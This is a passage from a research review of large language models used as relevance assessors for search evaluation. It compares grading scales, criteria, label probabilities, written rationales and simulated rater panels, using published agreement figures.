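The yes/no labels came from the prompt by Faggioli and colleagues, and the grades came from UMBRELA. Two other methods used nuggets, which are questions or facts to check a document against. In Exam, the model writes ten questions from the query alone and then judges how well a document answers each one. In AutoNuggetizer, it extracts up to 30 facts from documents already judged relevant, keeps the 20 most important, and checks whether a document supports each fact fully, partly or not at all.

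For preferences, Arabzadeh and Clarke wrote their own prompt. The model compared each pair of documents twice, with the order swapped, and they recorded a tie if the two answers conflicted. A document's score was the number of comparisons it won. Comparing every pair would take about 23,000 comparisons for a query with 215 judged passages. They sampled fewer than seven comparisons per document, or about 1,500 for such a query, which is still far more work than grading each passage once.

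Arabzadeh and Clarke first tested whether each method ordered documents as the human grades do. For each query, they sorted the documents into "best" (the highest grade given for that query), "unacceptable" (grade 0) and "acceptable" (everything between). Preferences put the best documents above the unacceptable ones 91% of the time, averaged over the four datasets, compared with 79% for UMBRELA and 77% for AutoNuggetizer. Preferences also did best at separating the best documents from the acceptable ones, at 71%. Yes/no labels gave both documents the same label in 77% of those pairs.

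This test rewards fine-grained scores as well as good judgment. A yes/no grader that correctly accepts both a good passage and an excellent one gets no credit for the pair because it scores them the same, while counts of wins seldom tie. Part of the advantage of preferences therefore comes from the format. The human "preferences" were also inferred from grades, so the test doesn't show how well the model agrees with people who compare two documents directly.

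The second test was whether the methods ranked search systems in the same order as the human labels do. Since preferences have no grades to put into nDCG, Arabzadeh and Clarke used a measure called compatibility, which scores how closely a run matches the ideal order of documents under each method, giving more weight to the top ranks. They computed Kendall's tau between the ranking of systems by compatibility and the official ranking by nDCG@10. ANTIQUE had too few runs for this test.

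| Source of the judgments | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels | 0.953 | 0.956 | 0.916 |
| Yes/no | 0.869 | 0.922 | 0.904 |
| UMBRELA | 0.920 | 0.894 | 0.890 |
| Preferences | 0.911 | 0.852 | 0.816 |
| Exam, best-answered question | 0.881 | 0.890 | 0.863 |
| AutoNuggetizer, all nuggets | 0.863 | 0.866 | 0.769 |

The first row shows how much tau falls from the change of measure alone. Compared with that baseline, yes/no labels on the 2021 collection lost almost nothing. UMBRELA was first or second every year. Yes/no labels could rank systems this well despite their many ties because each system's score is an average over dozens of queries. Arabzadeh and Clarke add that the official ranking is based on grades, which may favour methods that imitate grading.

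The results of the nugget methods depended heavily on how the nuggets were added up. For AutoNuggetizer on the 2020 collection, tau ranged from 0.685 to 0.866 across six formulas, which differed in how they weighted less important facts and whether they gave credit for partial support.

Godfrey, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Likert or Not*, found that letting models compare documents had mixed effects on their labels. They gave four models whole lists of documents to rank and score from 0 to 10, and compared these scores with ones from the same models reading one document at a time. They used the area under the precision-recall curve to measure how well the scores separated relevant from irrelevant documents. At least one of the two list methods was significantly better in 10 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, and both were significantly worse in 17. The list methods also used about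 3.4 times as many tokens. On two private collections of tax and accounting documents, however, ranking whole lists gave a better order than separate scores for every model, mostly by a small margin.

### Grading criteria separately

Asking for scores on topicality and trust gave the largest gain in the 32-prompt experiment, but the model gave those scores and the overall score in a single response. Farzi and Dietz use a separate call for each criterion. The model grades the passage from 0 to 3 on exactness (how precisely it answers the query), coverage (how much of it is about the query), topicality (whether it is about the whole query and not just one word of it) and contextual fit (whether it gives useful background). In a fifth call, the model receives the query, the passage, the four grades and UMBRELA's grade definitions, and gives the final label.

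They also tried adding up the four grades. A sum of 10 to 12 becomes a 3, 7 to 9 a 2, 5 or 6 a 1, and anything lower a 0. They chose these thresholds using a separate set of human labels. The two methods can give different grades. For the query "dog age by teeth", a passage on when puppies get their teeth received 2 for exactness, 2 for coverage, 3 for topicality and 3 for contextual fit. These add up to 10, which would make it a 3, but in the fifth call the model gave it a 2, which was also the human grade.

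In the LLMJudge contest, the five-call method had a tau of 0.948 with the human ranking of systems, among the highest of all entries. But its kappa at TREC's cut-off was only 0.27, because half of its labels, shown in the 4,412-pair table above, are 2s. The sums had a higher kappa, 0.35, and a slightly lower tau, 0.930. The entry with the highest kappa at that cut-off, 0.43, had a tau of 0.909. Farzi and Dietz conclude that criteria are suitable for comparing systems, but that labels for training a search model need higher agreement on individual pairs.

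The contest entries used different models, so they can't show whether the criteria help. In the 2025 paper, Farzi and Dietz compare the five-call method with UMBRELA's direct label on the same models. The table gives Kendall's tau for system rankings by nDCG@10 and lists the criteria first and UMBRELA second.

| Model | Deep Learning 2019 | Deep Learning 2020 | LLMJudge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
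| FLAN-T5-large | 0.923 / 0.862 | 0.867 / 0.717 | 0.924 / 0.868 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.871 / 0.894 | 0.871 / 0.870 | 0.952 / 0.931 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.856 / 0.869 | 0.927 / 0.911 | 0.952 / 0.946 |

The gain is clear for FLAN-T5-large, the smallest model. For the two Llama models the differences are small, some positive and some negative. With Llama-3-8B, the criteria also took more than five times as long to run.

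It is also unclear whether the model needs all four criteria. In 69% of the pairs, it graded all of them high (2 or 3) or all of them low (0 or 1), so the extra grades often added little. Farzi and Dietz tested each criterion alone with the two Llama models on three datasets. Exactness alone averaged a tau of 0.914 over the six combinations, compared with 0.905 for all four criteria together. They still recommend using all four because the best single criterion varied between combinations. A person can also check the separate grades to see why a passage got its label.

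More elaborate criteria have not clearly improved on this. In *TRUE*, Dewan, Liu and Shah (2025) gave OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, batches of pairs with equal numbers of each human grade. The model explained the grades, then wrote rules for each under five headings: intent, coverage, specificity, accuracy and usefulness. Llama models applied the rules. On Deep Learning 2019, kappa was 0.25 on four grades and 0.46 with TREC's cut-off, about the same as UMBRELA's prompt achieved with Llama-3.3-70B.

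A fixed list of criteria may fit some queries badly. *From Relevance to Utility* (2026), which describes the search system of the Chinese AI assistant Yuanbao, argues that news needs to be recent and medical advice to come from an authority. In its method, three models answer each query using live web search, and a further prompt extracts candidate criteria from their answers. A model then turns these into specific checks, with weights for what a document should contain and deductions for faults.

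Splitting a judgment into parts can also make it worse. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study in which a single overall judgment with a detailed rubric beat separate checks on tasks where completeness mattered. The separate checks made omissions harder to notice.

### How many grades to use

A finer scale adds information when the model can distinguish documents that a coarser scale would give the same label, but it adds noise when the model has no stable basis for choosing between neighbouring numbers. To find where the gains stop, Godfrey and colleagues had GPT-4o score documents on five scales, ranked the documents by score and computed nDCG@10 on ten datasets.

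| Points on the scale | Average of ten datasets | Deep Learning 2019 | Touché |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.527 | 0.645 | 0.427 |
| 3 | 0.558 | 0.711 | 0.417 |
| 5 | 0.568 | 0.736 | 0.400 |
| 7 | 0.574 | 0.747 | 0.387 |
| 11 | 0.571 | 0.737 | 0.359 |

Adding a third point to the scale produces about two thirds of the average gain, and adding points beyond seven brings no further improvement. Results on Touché, a collection of arguments on controversial questions, got worse with every increase in scale size. Zhuang and colleagues found a similar limit with their Google model, whose rankings were about equally good on scales from 0–4 to 0–8 but worse on 0–9 and 0–10.

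Both studies measured how well the scores order documents, which is a different task from reproducing an assessor's grades. If the human labels have four grades, researchers must merge an 11-point score into four to compute kappa, and the extra distinctions mostly disappear. A seven-point scale may therefore be useful for ranking documents without making the labels more accurate.

Research on judging other kinds of text has not found one scale that is always best either. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models score 150 items, such as summaries and chatbot answers, on three scales. They measured agreement between the average human score and the average model score with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the scores are identical. It was 0.853 on a scale of 0 to 5, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100.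 These results are little evidence about how fine a scale should be, because the raters could use fractions on all three and agreement was lowest on the middle one. The ranking of the scales also changed between tasks, each of which had only 25 items.

*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) tested five score ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, in 30 combinations of model and dataset. Each range was best in at least one combination. Choosing the scoring method with held-out human labels worked better than always using 1–5 or 1–10.

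### Scores from label probabilities

Before a model writes a label, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The usual practice is to keep only the label that the model writes, which at temperature zero is the most likely one. Zhuang and colleagues instead used all the labels to compute an expected relevance. If s_k is the log-likelihood of label k and y_k is its numeric value, then

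p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j), and expected relevance = Σ_k p_k × y_k

The first formula makes the probabilities of the allowed labels add up to 1, and the second takes their weighted average. Suppose a model assigns these probabilities to two passages:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Written label | Expected relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Passage A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 2 | 2.10 |
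| Passage B | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 2 | 1.45 |

Passages A and B both get a 2, although the model leans towards a 3 for A and a 1 for B. *TrustJudge* (2025) identifies this loss of information as a main reason a judge's scores conflict with its own comparisons of the same texts.

In the ranking experiment by Zhuang and colleagues, the probabilities mattered more than the number of labels:

| Labels | nDCG@10 from the written label | nDCG@10 from expected relevance |
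| --- | --- | --- |
| Three, in words | 0.399 | 0.499 |
| Four, in words | 0.426 | 0.497 |
| 0 to 4 | 0.445 | 0.502 |

A finer scale improves written labels because it produces fewer ties. Expected relevance already breaks most ties, so extra labels add almost nothing to it. Using only the likelihood of the highest label worked about as well as the full average. Zhuang and colleagues take this as a sign that the intermediate options help by drawing the model's attention to finer differences in relevance, more than by adding numbers to the average.

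Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, found the same advantage outside search, in picking the better of two chatbot responses. The probability-weighted average score beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 cases. On a scale of 1 to 9, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of the pairs, and the average picked the right response in 72% of those ties. Moving to a 99-point scale raised ties between the most likely scores to 20%, but cut ties between averages rounded to whole numbers from 16% to 3%.

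Some commercial models don't provide the token probabilities this method needs. The probabilities are also less useful when nearly all the weight is on one label. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* found that models were almost always fully confident in their relevance labels, whether or not the passage was relevant. Wang and colleagues found that the probabilities became more concentrated when the model explained its reasoning before scoring.

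An expected relevance of 1.45 still has to be converted to a label. Rounding makes passage B a 1, which is below TREC's cut-off for relevance, although its written label of 2 would count as relevant. Rounding may not be the best rule, since a lenient model would need higher thresholds, and setting those requires human labels. Zhuang and colleagues tested only rankings and left open whether such scores would produce better relevance labels.

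## Asking for a written rationale

The Thomas template and UMBRELA ask the model only for scores. Other prompts also ask for a rationale, a written reason for the label. People use rationales to improve the label by making the model reason first, to let a person audit the label afterwards, and to train other models. Success at one of these uses is weak evidence of success at the others. A rationale can convince an auditor without having made the label more accurate, and one that a model wrote to justify a known label can still be good training material.

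### Reason first or label first

A model generates its output in order, so a written reason can influence the label only if it comes before the label. If the label comes first, the reason can depend on it.

Benescu and de Jong (2026), in *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval*, give an example in which Llama-3.1-8B graded a passage about dolphin fish for the query "do goldfish grow". The prompt asked only for a number, but the model wrote a 2 and then added an explanation. In the explanation, it wrote that the passage doesn't cover whether goldfish grow and called it related to the query, which is the definition of a 1.

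The order of the output fields is part of the prompt's design. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of reranking, uses one prompt that asks for a concise reason and then a true/false answer. Another prompt asks for reasoning, then a score from 0 to 4, then a true/false answer, so the final answer can draw on both the reasoning and the score.

Reasoning models generate reasoning before the visible response, so even a label at the start of the response may rest on a lot of reasoning. An explanation after the label is new text and may not match that earlier reasoning. *TaxoBench* (2026) ran each of its models at the lowest and highest effort settings and found that the lowest setting does not always disable reasoning. A "no rationale" result from a reasoning model may therefore still involve reasoning that the prompt did not request.

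### The NormasTCU comparison

*NormasTCU* tested the same prompt with and without a rationale. Its 14,469 documents are rules and regulations of the Brazilian Federal Court of Accounts, and its 46 queries come from frequent searches by the court's users. Four auditors who help curate the documents graded 812 query-document pairs as irrelevant (0), partially relevant (1) or relevant (2), though not every auditor judged every pair.

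The auditors had only the query, with no statement of what the searcher wanted. "Rules of procedure", for example, could mean the court's own rules or those of its training institute, and other acts have amended both. All the auditors who judged a pair agreed in 54% of cases, mostly on irrelevant pairs. On 18% of pairs, one auditor gave a 0 and another a 2.

The models were DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Sabiazinho-4, which specialises in Brazilian Portuguese. The plain prompt asked for a score in JSON. The rationale prompt had the same role, definitions and rules, but required a written justification before the score in the JSON. The errors below are measured against the average of the auditors' grades for each pair, and the reference labels are those averages rounded to whole grades.

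| Grader | Labels of 0 | Labels of 1 | Labels of 2 | Mean signed error | Mean absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference labels | 513 | 145 | 154 | n/a | n/a |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, plain | 420 | 237 | 155 | +0.08 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, rationale | 397 | 208 | 207 | +0.18 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 mini, plain | 215 | 332 | 265 | +0.47 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 mini, rationale | 216 | 345 | 251 | +0.45 | 0.58 |
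| Sabiazinho-4, plain | 290 | 184 | 338 | +0.47 | 0.64 |
| Sabiazinho-4, rationale | 209 | 306 | 297 | +0.52 | 0.66 |

Asking for a rationale lowered the mean absolute error by 0.02 with GPT-5 mini and raised it by 0.02 with the other two models. The choice of model mattered far more. All six graders overrated relevance, though DeepSeek overrated it much less than the others. Some of the absolute error is unavoidable, because a whole-number grade can't match an average such as 0.5.

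Average error changed little, but the labels changed more. With the rationale, Sabiazinho gave 81 fewer 0s and 122 more 1s. On the 360 pairs that the auditors unanimously called irrelevant, its accuracy fell from 62% to 48%. Its average error hardly changed, probably because the extra 1s also replaced some labels that were wrong by two grades. DeepSeek instead gave fewer 1s and 52 more 2s. So the rationale had no consistent effect on the labels' accuracy.

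Asking for a rationale barely changed GPT-5 mini's labels. Quadratic weighted kappa between its labels with and without a rationale was 0.91, compared with 0.82 for DeepSeek and 0.83 for Sabiazinho. GPT-5 mini is a reasoning model, and *NormasTCU* left its reasoning at the default setting, so the model probably reasoned before answering under both prompts.

The models' agreement with individual auditors ranged from a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.32, for Sabiazinho with the plain prompt, to 0.53, for DeepSeek with the rationale. The lowest agreement between two auditors was 0.55, slightly above the highest between a model and an auditor. Graders that overrated less tended to agree better with the auditors.

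*NormasTCU* nevertheless recommends the rationale prompt because it generally gave better rankings of search systems. The experiment used only one wording of each prompt. In the paraphrase test by Thomas and colleagues, rewording alone changed kappa by up to 0.22, so another pair of prompts could well show a difference in either direction.

A grader that can't write text also did fairly well on these pairs. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that picks from a list of options and returns probabilities. Its quadratic weighted kappa with the reference labels was 0.52. Reference labels are usually easier to match than one person's grades, so this figure isn't comparable with the range above. Jev's average grade, which can be compared, was 0.83, against 0.56 for the reference labels, 0.67 and 0.77 for DeepSeek, and more than 1 for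 the other four graders. Jev therefore overrated less than GPT-5 mini and Sabiazinho did with a written rationale.

### Reasoning models as graders

Benescu and de Jong had GPT-5.1 grade the 9,260 passages of Deep Learning 2019 with its reasoning off and on. The prompt defined the four grades and gave an example of each, and the model had to answer with a single number. The human assessors' average grade was 0.79. GPT-5.1 averaged 1.03 without reasoning and 1.23 with it, so reasoning nearly doubled its gap from the human average. The smaller open model gpt-oss-20b also gave higher grades with reasoning.

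Benescu and de Jong argue that the human labels are at fault. With reasoning, GPT-5.1 gave a 3 to 94 passages that the assessors had graded 0, about twice as many as without it. Benescu and de Jong reread all 94 and concluded that the model was wrong about only five. Some of their examples are convincing, such as a passage that says "One slice of cheese instead of two", which the assessors graded 0 for a query about the difference between a McDouble and a double cheeseburger. Others are doubtful. They also side with the model on the query "example of monotonic function", where the passage describes a share that grew "monotonically" from one election to the next.

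This evidence is weak because Benescu and de Jong knew both labels when they reread the passages and had no second, independent reader. The 94 passages also explain little of the increase. A rise of 0.2 in the average over 9,260 passages amounts to about 1,850 grade steps, and 94 passages can contribute at most 282. Much of the rest came from passages that the assessors graded 0 and the model graded 1, which Benescu and de Jong did not reread.

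Dewan and colleagues tested written reasoning with ordinary models, using two versions of TRUE. In one, the Llama models applied the rules and gave a label directly. In the other, they first reasoned about the passage under each of the five headings. The table shows Kendall's tau with the human ranking of systems by nDCG@10, without and with the reasoning, in that order. Dewan and colleagues don't report kappa separately for the two versions.

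| Model | Deep Learning 2019 | Deep Learning 2020 | LLMJudge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.857 / 0.863 | 0.919 / 0.919 | 0.845 / 0.849 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.921 / 0.894 | 0.840 / 0.873 | 0.556 / 0.701 |

Written reasoning made almost no difference to the large model's results, but it helped the small model on two collections and hurt it on the third. The biggest gain came where the rules had worked badly without it. UMBRELA's prompt reached 0.931 on LLMJudge with the same small model and no written reasoning.

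Reasoning has produced clearer gains in other kinds of judging. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports an average score of 84.5 for a model with reasoning and 75.6 without it on M-RewardBench, a multilingual test for judges. The gain depends on the model. In *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026), GPT-5.4's kappa rose from 0.70 with no reasoning to 0.76 with low reasoning effort and then levelled off, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's stayed at about 0.79 at every setting.

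*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports a similar split between models. More reasoning raised gpt-oss-120b's agreement with the reference verdicts from 0.72 to 0.84. Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement was 0.84 at both its default and high settings, but the cost of 200 gradings rose from about $7 to $29.

Relevance judging may benefit less from a rationale because much of the difficulty lies outside the text. A model can find a gap in a proof by working through its steps, but it can't find out what a searcher wanted by thinking longer about a short query. This would fit the experiment by Keller and colleagues, where machine-written descriptions of the need helped only if the writing model had seen judged passages.

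### Whether models find the relevant passages

A label can be correct even though the model relied on the wrong part of the document. *LLMs as Assessors* checked for this using two Wikipedia collections from INEX, an evaluation campaign for search in structured documents. In 2009 and 2010, INEX assessors highlighted exactly the text in each document that was relevant to the query. Together, the collections have 120 judged queries and 10,329 relevant documents.

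The researchers gave the model six examples, each with a query, a fuller description of the need, a document and the text people had highlighted in it. They then asked the model to copy out the relevant parts of a new document. A program matched the output to the document by finding their longest common subsequence, the longest series of characters that appears in the same order in both. Precision is the share of the model's text that people had highlighted, and recall is the share of the highlighted text that the model found. The table gives averages over all relevant documents for two of the three sets of examples, one with very short documents and one with longer ones.

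| Model and examples | Precision, 2009 | Recall, 2009 | Precision, 2010 | Recall, 2010 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, short | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, longer | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, short | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, longer | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.84 |

Recall is easy to inflate, since a model that copied out the whole document would score 1. With the longer examples, Llama marked more than half of the document in 81% of the 2009 cases. GPT-4.1 mini marked more text than the assessors in 72% of the 2010 cases. Even in its best configuration, nearly 40% of the text it marked was text the assessors had left out.

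Both models did worse when the relevant text was scattered or made up a small part of a long document, which is where a reviewer would most want help finding the evidence. With the longer examples on the 2009 collection, GPT-4.1 mini's precision, averaged by query, was 0.62 for documents with one highlighted passage and 0.50 for documents with several.

On some pairs, both models had a precision of 0.2 or less with every set of examples. GPT-4o mini averaged 0.15 to 0.25 on these pairs, while the other two models averaged less than 0.08. *LLMs as Assessors* attributes the difference to stronger reasoning, but GPT-4o mini is not a reasoning model in the usual sense. The comparison also favours GPT-4o mini, because the researchers chose pairs on which the other two models had failed.

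INEX has little data on how well two people's highlights match, so it is unclear how far below human agreement these scores are. The test used only documents that people had judged relevant, so it doesn't show what a model would mark in an irrelevant one. For up to 340 of the 4,858 documents from 2009, GPT-4.1 mini replied that there was no relevant information.

The study used a separate prompt, without examples, to ask whether each document was relevant. It tested the irrelevant documents that ranked highest when the researchers merged the INEX runs.

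| Model | Relevant documents accepted, 2009 / 2010 | Irrelevant documents rejected, 2009 / 2010 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% / 94% | 30% / 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61% / 72% | 78% / 80% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57% / 64% | 81% / 83% |

Llama labelled nearly every document relevant. The two GPT models missed many relevant documents, whereas every grader in *NormasTCU* overestimated relevance. The GPT models may have missed these because INEX counts a document as relevant if an assessor highlighted any of it, and a model judging a long article as a whole may overlook one useful paragraph.

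The labels and the highlights came from separate calls, so a good highlight doesn't prove that the model used that passage when it labelled the document. The experiment measures how well a model can locate evidence when asked, which is useful for auditing but is only indirect evidence on whether the model chose correct labels for the right reason.

### Whether a rationale reflects the decision

Putting the reason first lets it influence the label, but does not guarantee that it will. The prompt alone may already make one grade very likely, and the model then writes a justification to fit. The high agreement in *NormasTCU* between labels given with and without a rationale suggests that this is common.

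*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) studied the reasoning that models write when answering pairs of yes/no questions. The unfaithful patterns it lists include fact manipulation and argument switching, where a model changes the facts or its line of argument between two questions that it should treat consistently. Each answer may look well reasoned when read alone. For relevance labels, a more direct test would be to change the rationale and see whether the label changes too.

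An auditor can still use a rationale that did not produce the label, by checking whether its statements about the document are true and whether they fit the definition of the grade. The goldfish explanation fails this check, so the auditor can catch the wrong label even though the model wrote the explanation after the label.

Quotations are the easiest rationales to check because a program can confirm that they are in the document. For GPT-4.1 mini on the 2009 INEX documents, 89% of the outputs contained fewer than 100 unmatched characters. But *LLMs as Assessors* also reports, from a preliminary analysis, that detailed step-by-step prompts led models to paraphrase instead of copying. Asking for more reasoning may therefore leave an auditor with fewer exact quotations to check.

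### Rationales as training data

A rationale used for training only needs to improve the trained model, even if it doesn't describe how anyone reached the label. *LLMs as Assessors* cites ExaRanker, a search model that Ferraretto and colleagues (2023) trained on a small number of examples with machine-written explanations. ExaRanker performed as well as models trained on many more examples without explanations.

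*Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) applies the idea to models that rate text. Most datasets of human ratings contain only the ratings, so the researchers used models to infer the reasoning behind them. The same base model did worse when trained on the ratings alone, which they attribute to the lack of intermediate reasoning. In another variant, a model received an item and its human rating, then explained how someone could arrive at that rating. These explanations are plausible, but the person who gave the rating may have had other reasons.

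A model can benefit from training on reasoning and still do worse when it has to write its reasoning out. *TFRank* (2025) trained a very small ranking model, with 0.6 billion parameters, partly on reasoning about relevance. Leaving that reasoning out of the training lowered the model's score by more than 8%. But making the finished model write out its reasoning before scoring a document cut its nDCG@10 from 18.3 to 9.5 on a scale of 100, which erased much of the gain from training. The model's relevance scores became more concentrated, much as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, and separated partly relevant documents less well.

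### Reviewers who see the machine's label first

Many teams have people check machine labels, assuming that reviewers will catch the errors. The check fails if the proposed label changes a reviewer's opinion, an effect called anchoring. *JurisTCU* (Fernandes, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of Brazilian court decisions built with such a check. GPT-4 graded 15 documents for each of 150 queries on a scale of 0 to 3, and one expert then reviewed the 2,250 labels.

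The 2025 description says the team applied the expert's suggested corrections, but gives no number. *NormasTCU*, by the same team, reports that the expert's review was fully consistent with the machine labels. The team attributes this to confirmation bias, since people tend to agree with a label they are reviewing unless it is plainly wrong.

Complete agreement is unusual in independent judgments of similar material. The four auditors in *NormasTCU* work for the same court and had only three grades, yet they were unanimous on barely half of the pairs. *Quati*, a collection of Brazilian web passages with machine labels, reports a kappa of 0.31 on four grades for a sample assessed by hand.

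JurisTCU's final labels also look too high. For each query, the team chose five of the 15 documents at random from far down the results of a word-matching search, expecting most of them to be irrelevant. There are 750 such documents, but only 430 of all the final labels are 0. This is only weak evidence of overrating, because some of the randomly chosen documents may be related to their queries.

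*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, by Laura Dietz, cites research in which people went along with a model even when it was wrong, a problem Dietz calls the "Rubber-Stamp Effect". Adding a rationale may not solve this. Fok and Weld (2024), also cited in the paper, conclude that explanations rarely help a person with AI advice do better than either the person or the AI alone. A fluent rationale can make a wrong label more convincing, and so can the records of debates between models that some workflows show to annotators.

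To settle the dispute over the 94 passages, Benescu and de Jong propose that trained annotators compare the human and machine labels and decide which is correct, possibly with the model's reasoning in front of them. Annotators who saw only the model's reasoning would have no argument for the human label. A fairer test would have them grade the passages without seeing either label.

Blind grading removes the anchor but loses any time that a proposed label might save. Dietz suggests a different division of work, in which a person first reads responses from several systems, in random order and without the systems' names, and highlights or notes the information that matters. A model then turns each note into a precise question and checks which responses answer it. The person can see what each question matches and reword it before accepting it. Dietz designed this prototype for judging long written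 answers, and the paper reports no trial of whether it leads to better judgments.

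## Simulating several graders in one prompt

People who hire crowd workers often collect several labels for the same pair and average them. If one worker is too strict and another misreads the page, their mistakes partly cancel out. Thomas and colleagues tried to get the same benefit from a simulated panel by asking GPT-4 to play five raters in a single response.

The panel, one of the five optional features in their 32-prompt experiment, lowered kappa in every comparison. They had expected it to help because they had found it useful in earlier work.

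### How the panel works

The prompt describes five search engine raters who evaluated the page and each "used their own independent judgement", and it requests a JSON list of scores instead of a single set. Because it is written in the past tense, as if the raters had already finished, the model fills in a record of their scores. The prompt does not describe how the raters differ.

If the prompt also includes aspects, the model writes three scores for each of the five raters (topicality, trust and overall), or 15 numbers in total. Thomas and colleagues average the five overall scores and ignore the rest. Overall scores of 2, 1, 1, 0 and 1, for example, give the page a score of 1. The model processes the page only once, which makes a panel much cheaper than five separate calls.

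### The effect on agreement

Each of the 16 prompts without a panel has a counterpart that adds a panel and is otherwise identical. Kappa was lower with the panel in all 16 pairs, by 0.13 on average (range 0.05 to 0.24). The table shows seven of the pairs.

| Other features in the prompt | Kappa, one grader | Kappa, five simulated raters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Role | 0.32 | 0.20 |
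| Description and narrative | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Aspects | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Role and aspects | 0.56 | 0.32 |
| Description, narrative and aspects | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Role, description, narrative and aspects | 0.61 | 0.51 |

The average loss was 0.17 with aspects and 0.09 without them, so the panel did the most damage to the better prompts.

The published figures also show what kind of mistakes the panel added. Because two thirds of the sample was relevant, a prompt's mean absolute error and kappa together give a rough count of the relevant pages it accepted. Thomas and colleagues published the actual counts for the best prompt without a panel. The other rows below are estimates from rounded figures and could be off by a few points.

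| Prompt | Mean absolute error | Relevant pages accepted | Irrelevant pages rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain, one grader | 0.34 | 51% | 96% |
| Plain, five raters | 0.46 | 33% | 96% |
| Best, one grader | 0.17 | 80% | 90% |
| Best, five raters | 0.26 | 64% | 95% |

The panel made GPT-4 stricter. GPT-4 was already stricter than the TREC assessors on this sample, so the panel moved it further from them. Many newer models overrate pages instead. A panel that made one of them stricter could raise the model's kappa even without improving its judgment.

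### The prompt with all five features

One result seems to favour the panel. The prompt with all five features had the lowest mean absolute error of the 32 prompts, at 0.16, although its kappa was only 0.51. It was the only prompt where adding the panel reduced the error.

These two figures are inconsistent. If two thirds of the pairs are relevant and a model gets 16% of them wrong, its kappa can't be much below 0.59, whatever mix of mistakes it makes. The confidence interval for this prompt's kappa, ±0.06, is also two to three times as wide as most of the others. The results for this prompt may cover a different set of pairs, or the error may come from a different calculation. Missing responses probably aren't the cause, since Thomas and colleagues report only 90 unreadable ones across all 32 prompts. Either way, the 0.16 is poor evidence that panels help.

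In the 2024 version of the paper, Thomas and colleagues also remark that the role sentence and the panel help when used together, but their kappas contradict this. Adding the role to a prompt that already had a panel raised kappa in one of eight cases, by 0.01, and lowered it in the other seven, by up to 0.10. Adding both features to a prompt that had neither lowered kappa in all eight cases, by 0.08 to 0.28. The first preprint, from 2023, has the same kappas but, instead of the remark, only a warning that the effects of the features do not necessarily add up.

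### Why the simulated raters are not independent

When the model writes the second rater's score, its input already includes the first rater's, and by the fifth rater it has four earlier scores to follow. Telling the model that the raters were independent doesn't remove those scores from its input. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the five raters as "not really independent labellers".

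*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024) shows that scores given in one response can be highly correlated. GPT-4 rated news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, in that order, in one response. The correlation between its coherence and consistency scores was 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. GPT-4's consistency score therefore added almost no information to its coherence score, although the two were supposed to measure different things.

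Stureborg and colleagues attribute this to anchoring on the earlier scores. The correlation alone doesn't prove that, because GPT-4 might also give similar scores in separate responses. They tested it more directly by changing the position of coherence in the list and measuring how well GPT-3.5's coherence scores agreed with the experts' scores. Agreement was slightly lower when other scores came before coherence. Kendall's tau was 0.400 when coherence came first, 0.391 second, 0.359 third and 0.368 last.

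*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tests how a score the judge did not give affects its grading. The researchers showed the judge a random earlier score for the text it was grading, always below the passing mark. The score carried no information about quality, so an independent judge would have ignored it. The researchers conclude that such scores compromise the judge's independence.

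### How much averaging can help

Suppose each of k raters makes errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two raters have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors is kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the mean:

variance of the mean = σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/k]

Only the second term shrinks as the panel grows. With five independent raters (ρ = 0), the variance falls to 0.2σ². With five raters whose correlation is 0.8, it falls only to 0.84σ², which reduces the typical error by about 8%. The table shows why adding more raters doesn't solve the problem.

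| Correlation between raters' errors | Variance with 5 raters | Variance with 50 raters | Independent raters that 5 are worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.20σ² | 0.02σ² | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60σ² | 0.51σ² | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.84σ² | 0.80σ² | 1.2 |
| 0.95 | 0.96σ² | 0.95σ² | 1.0 |

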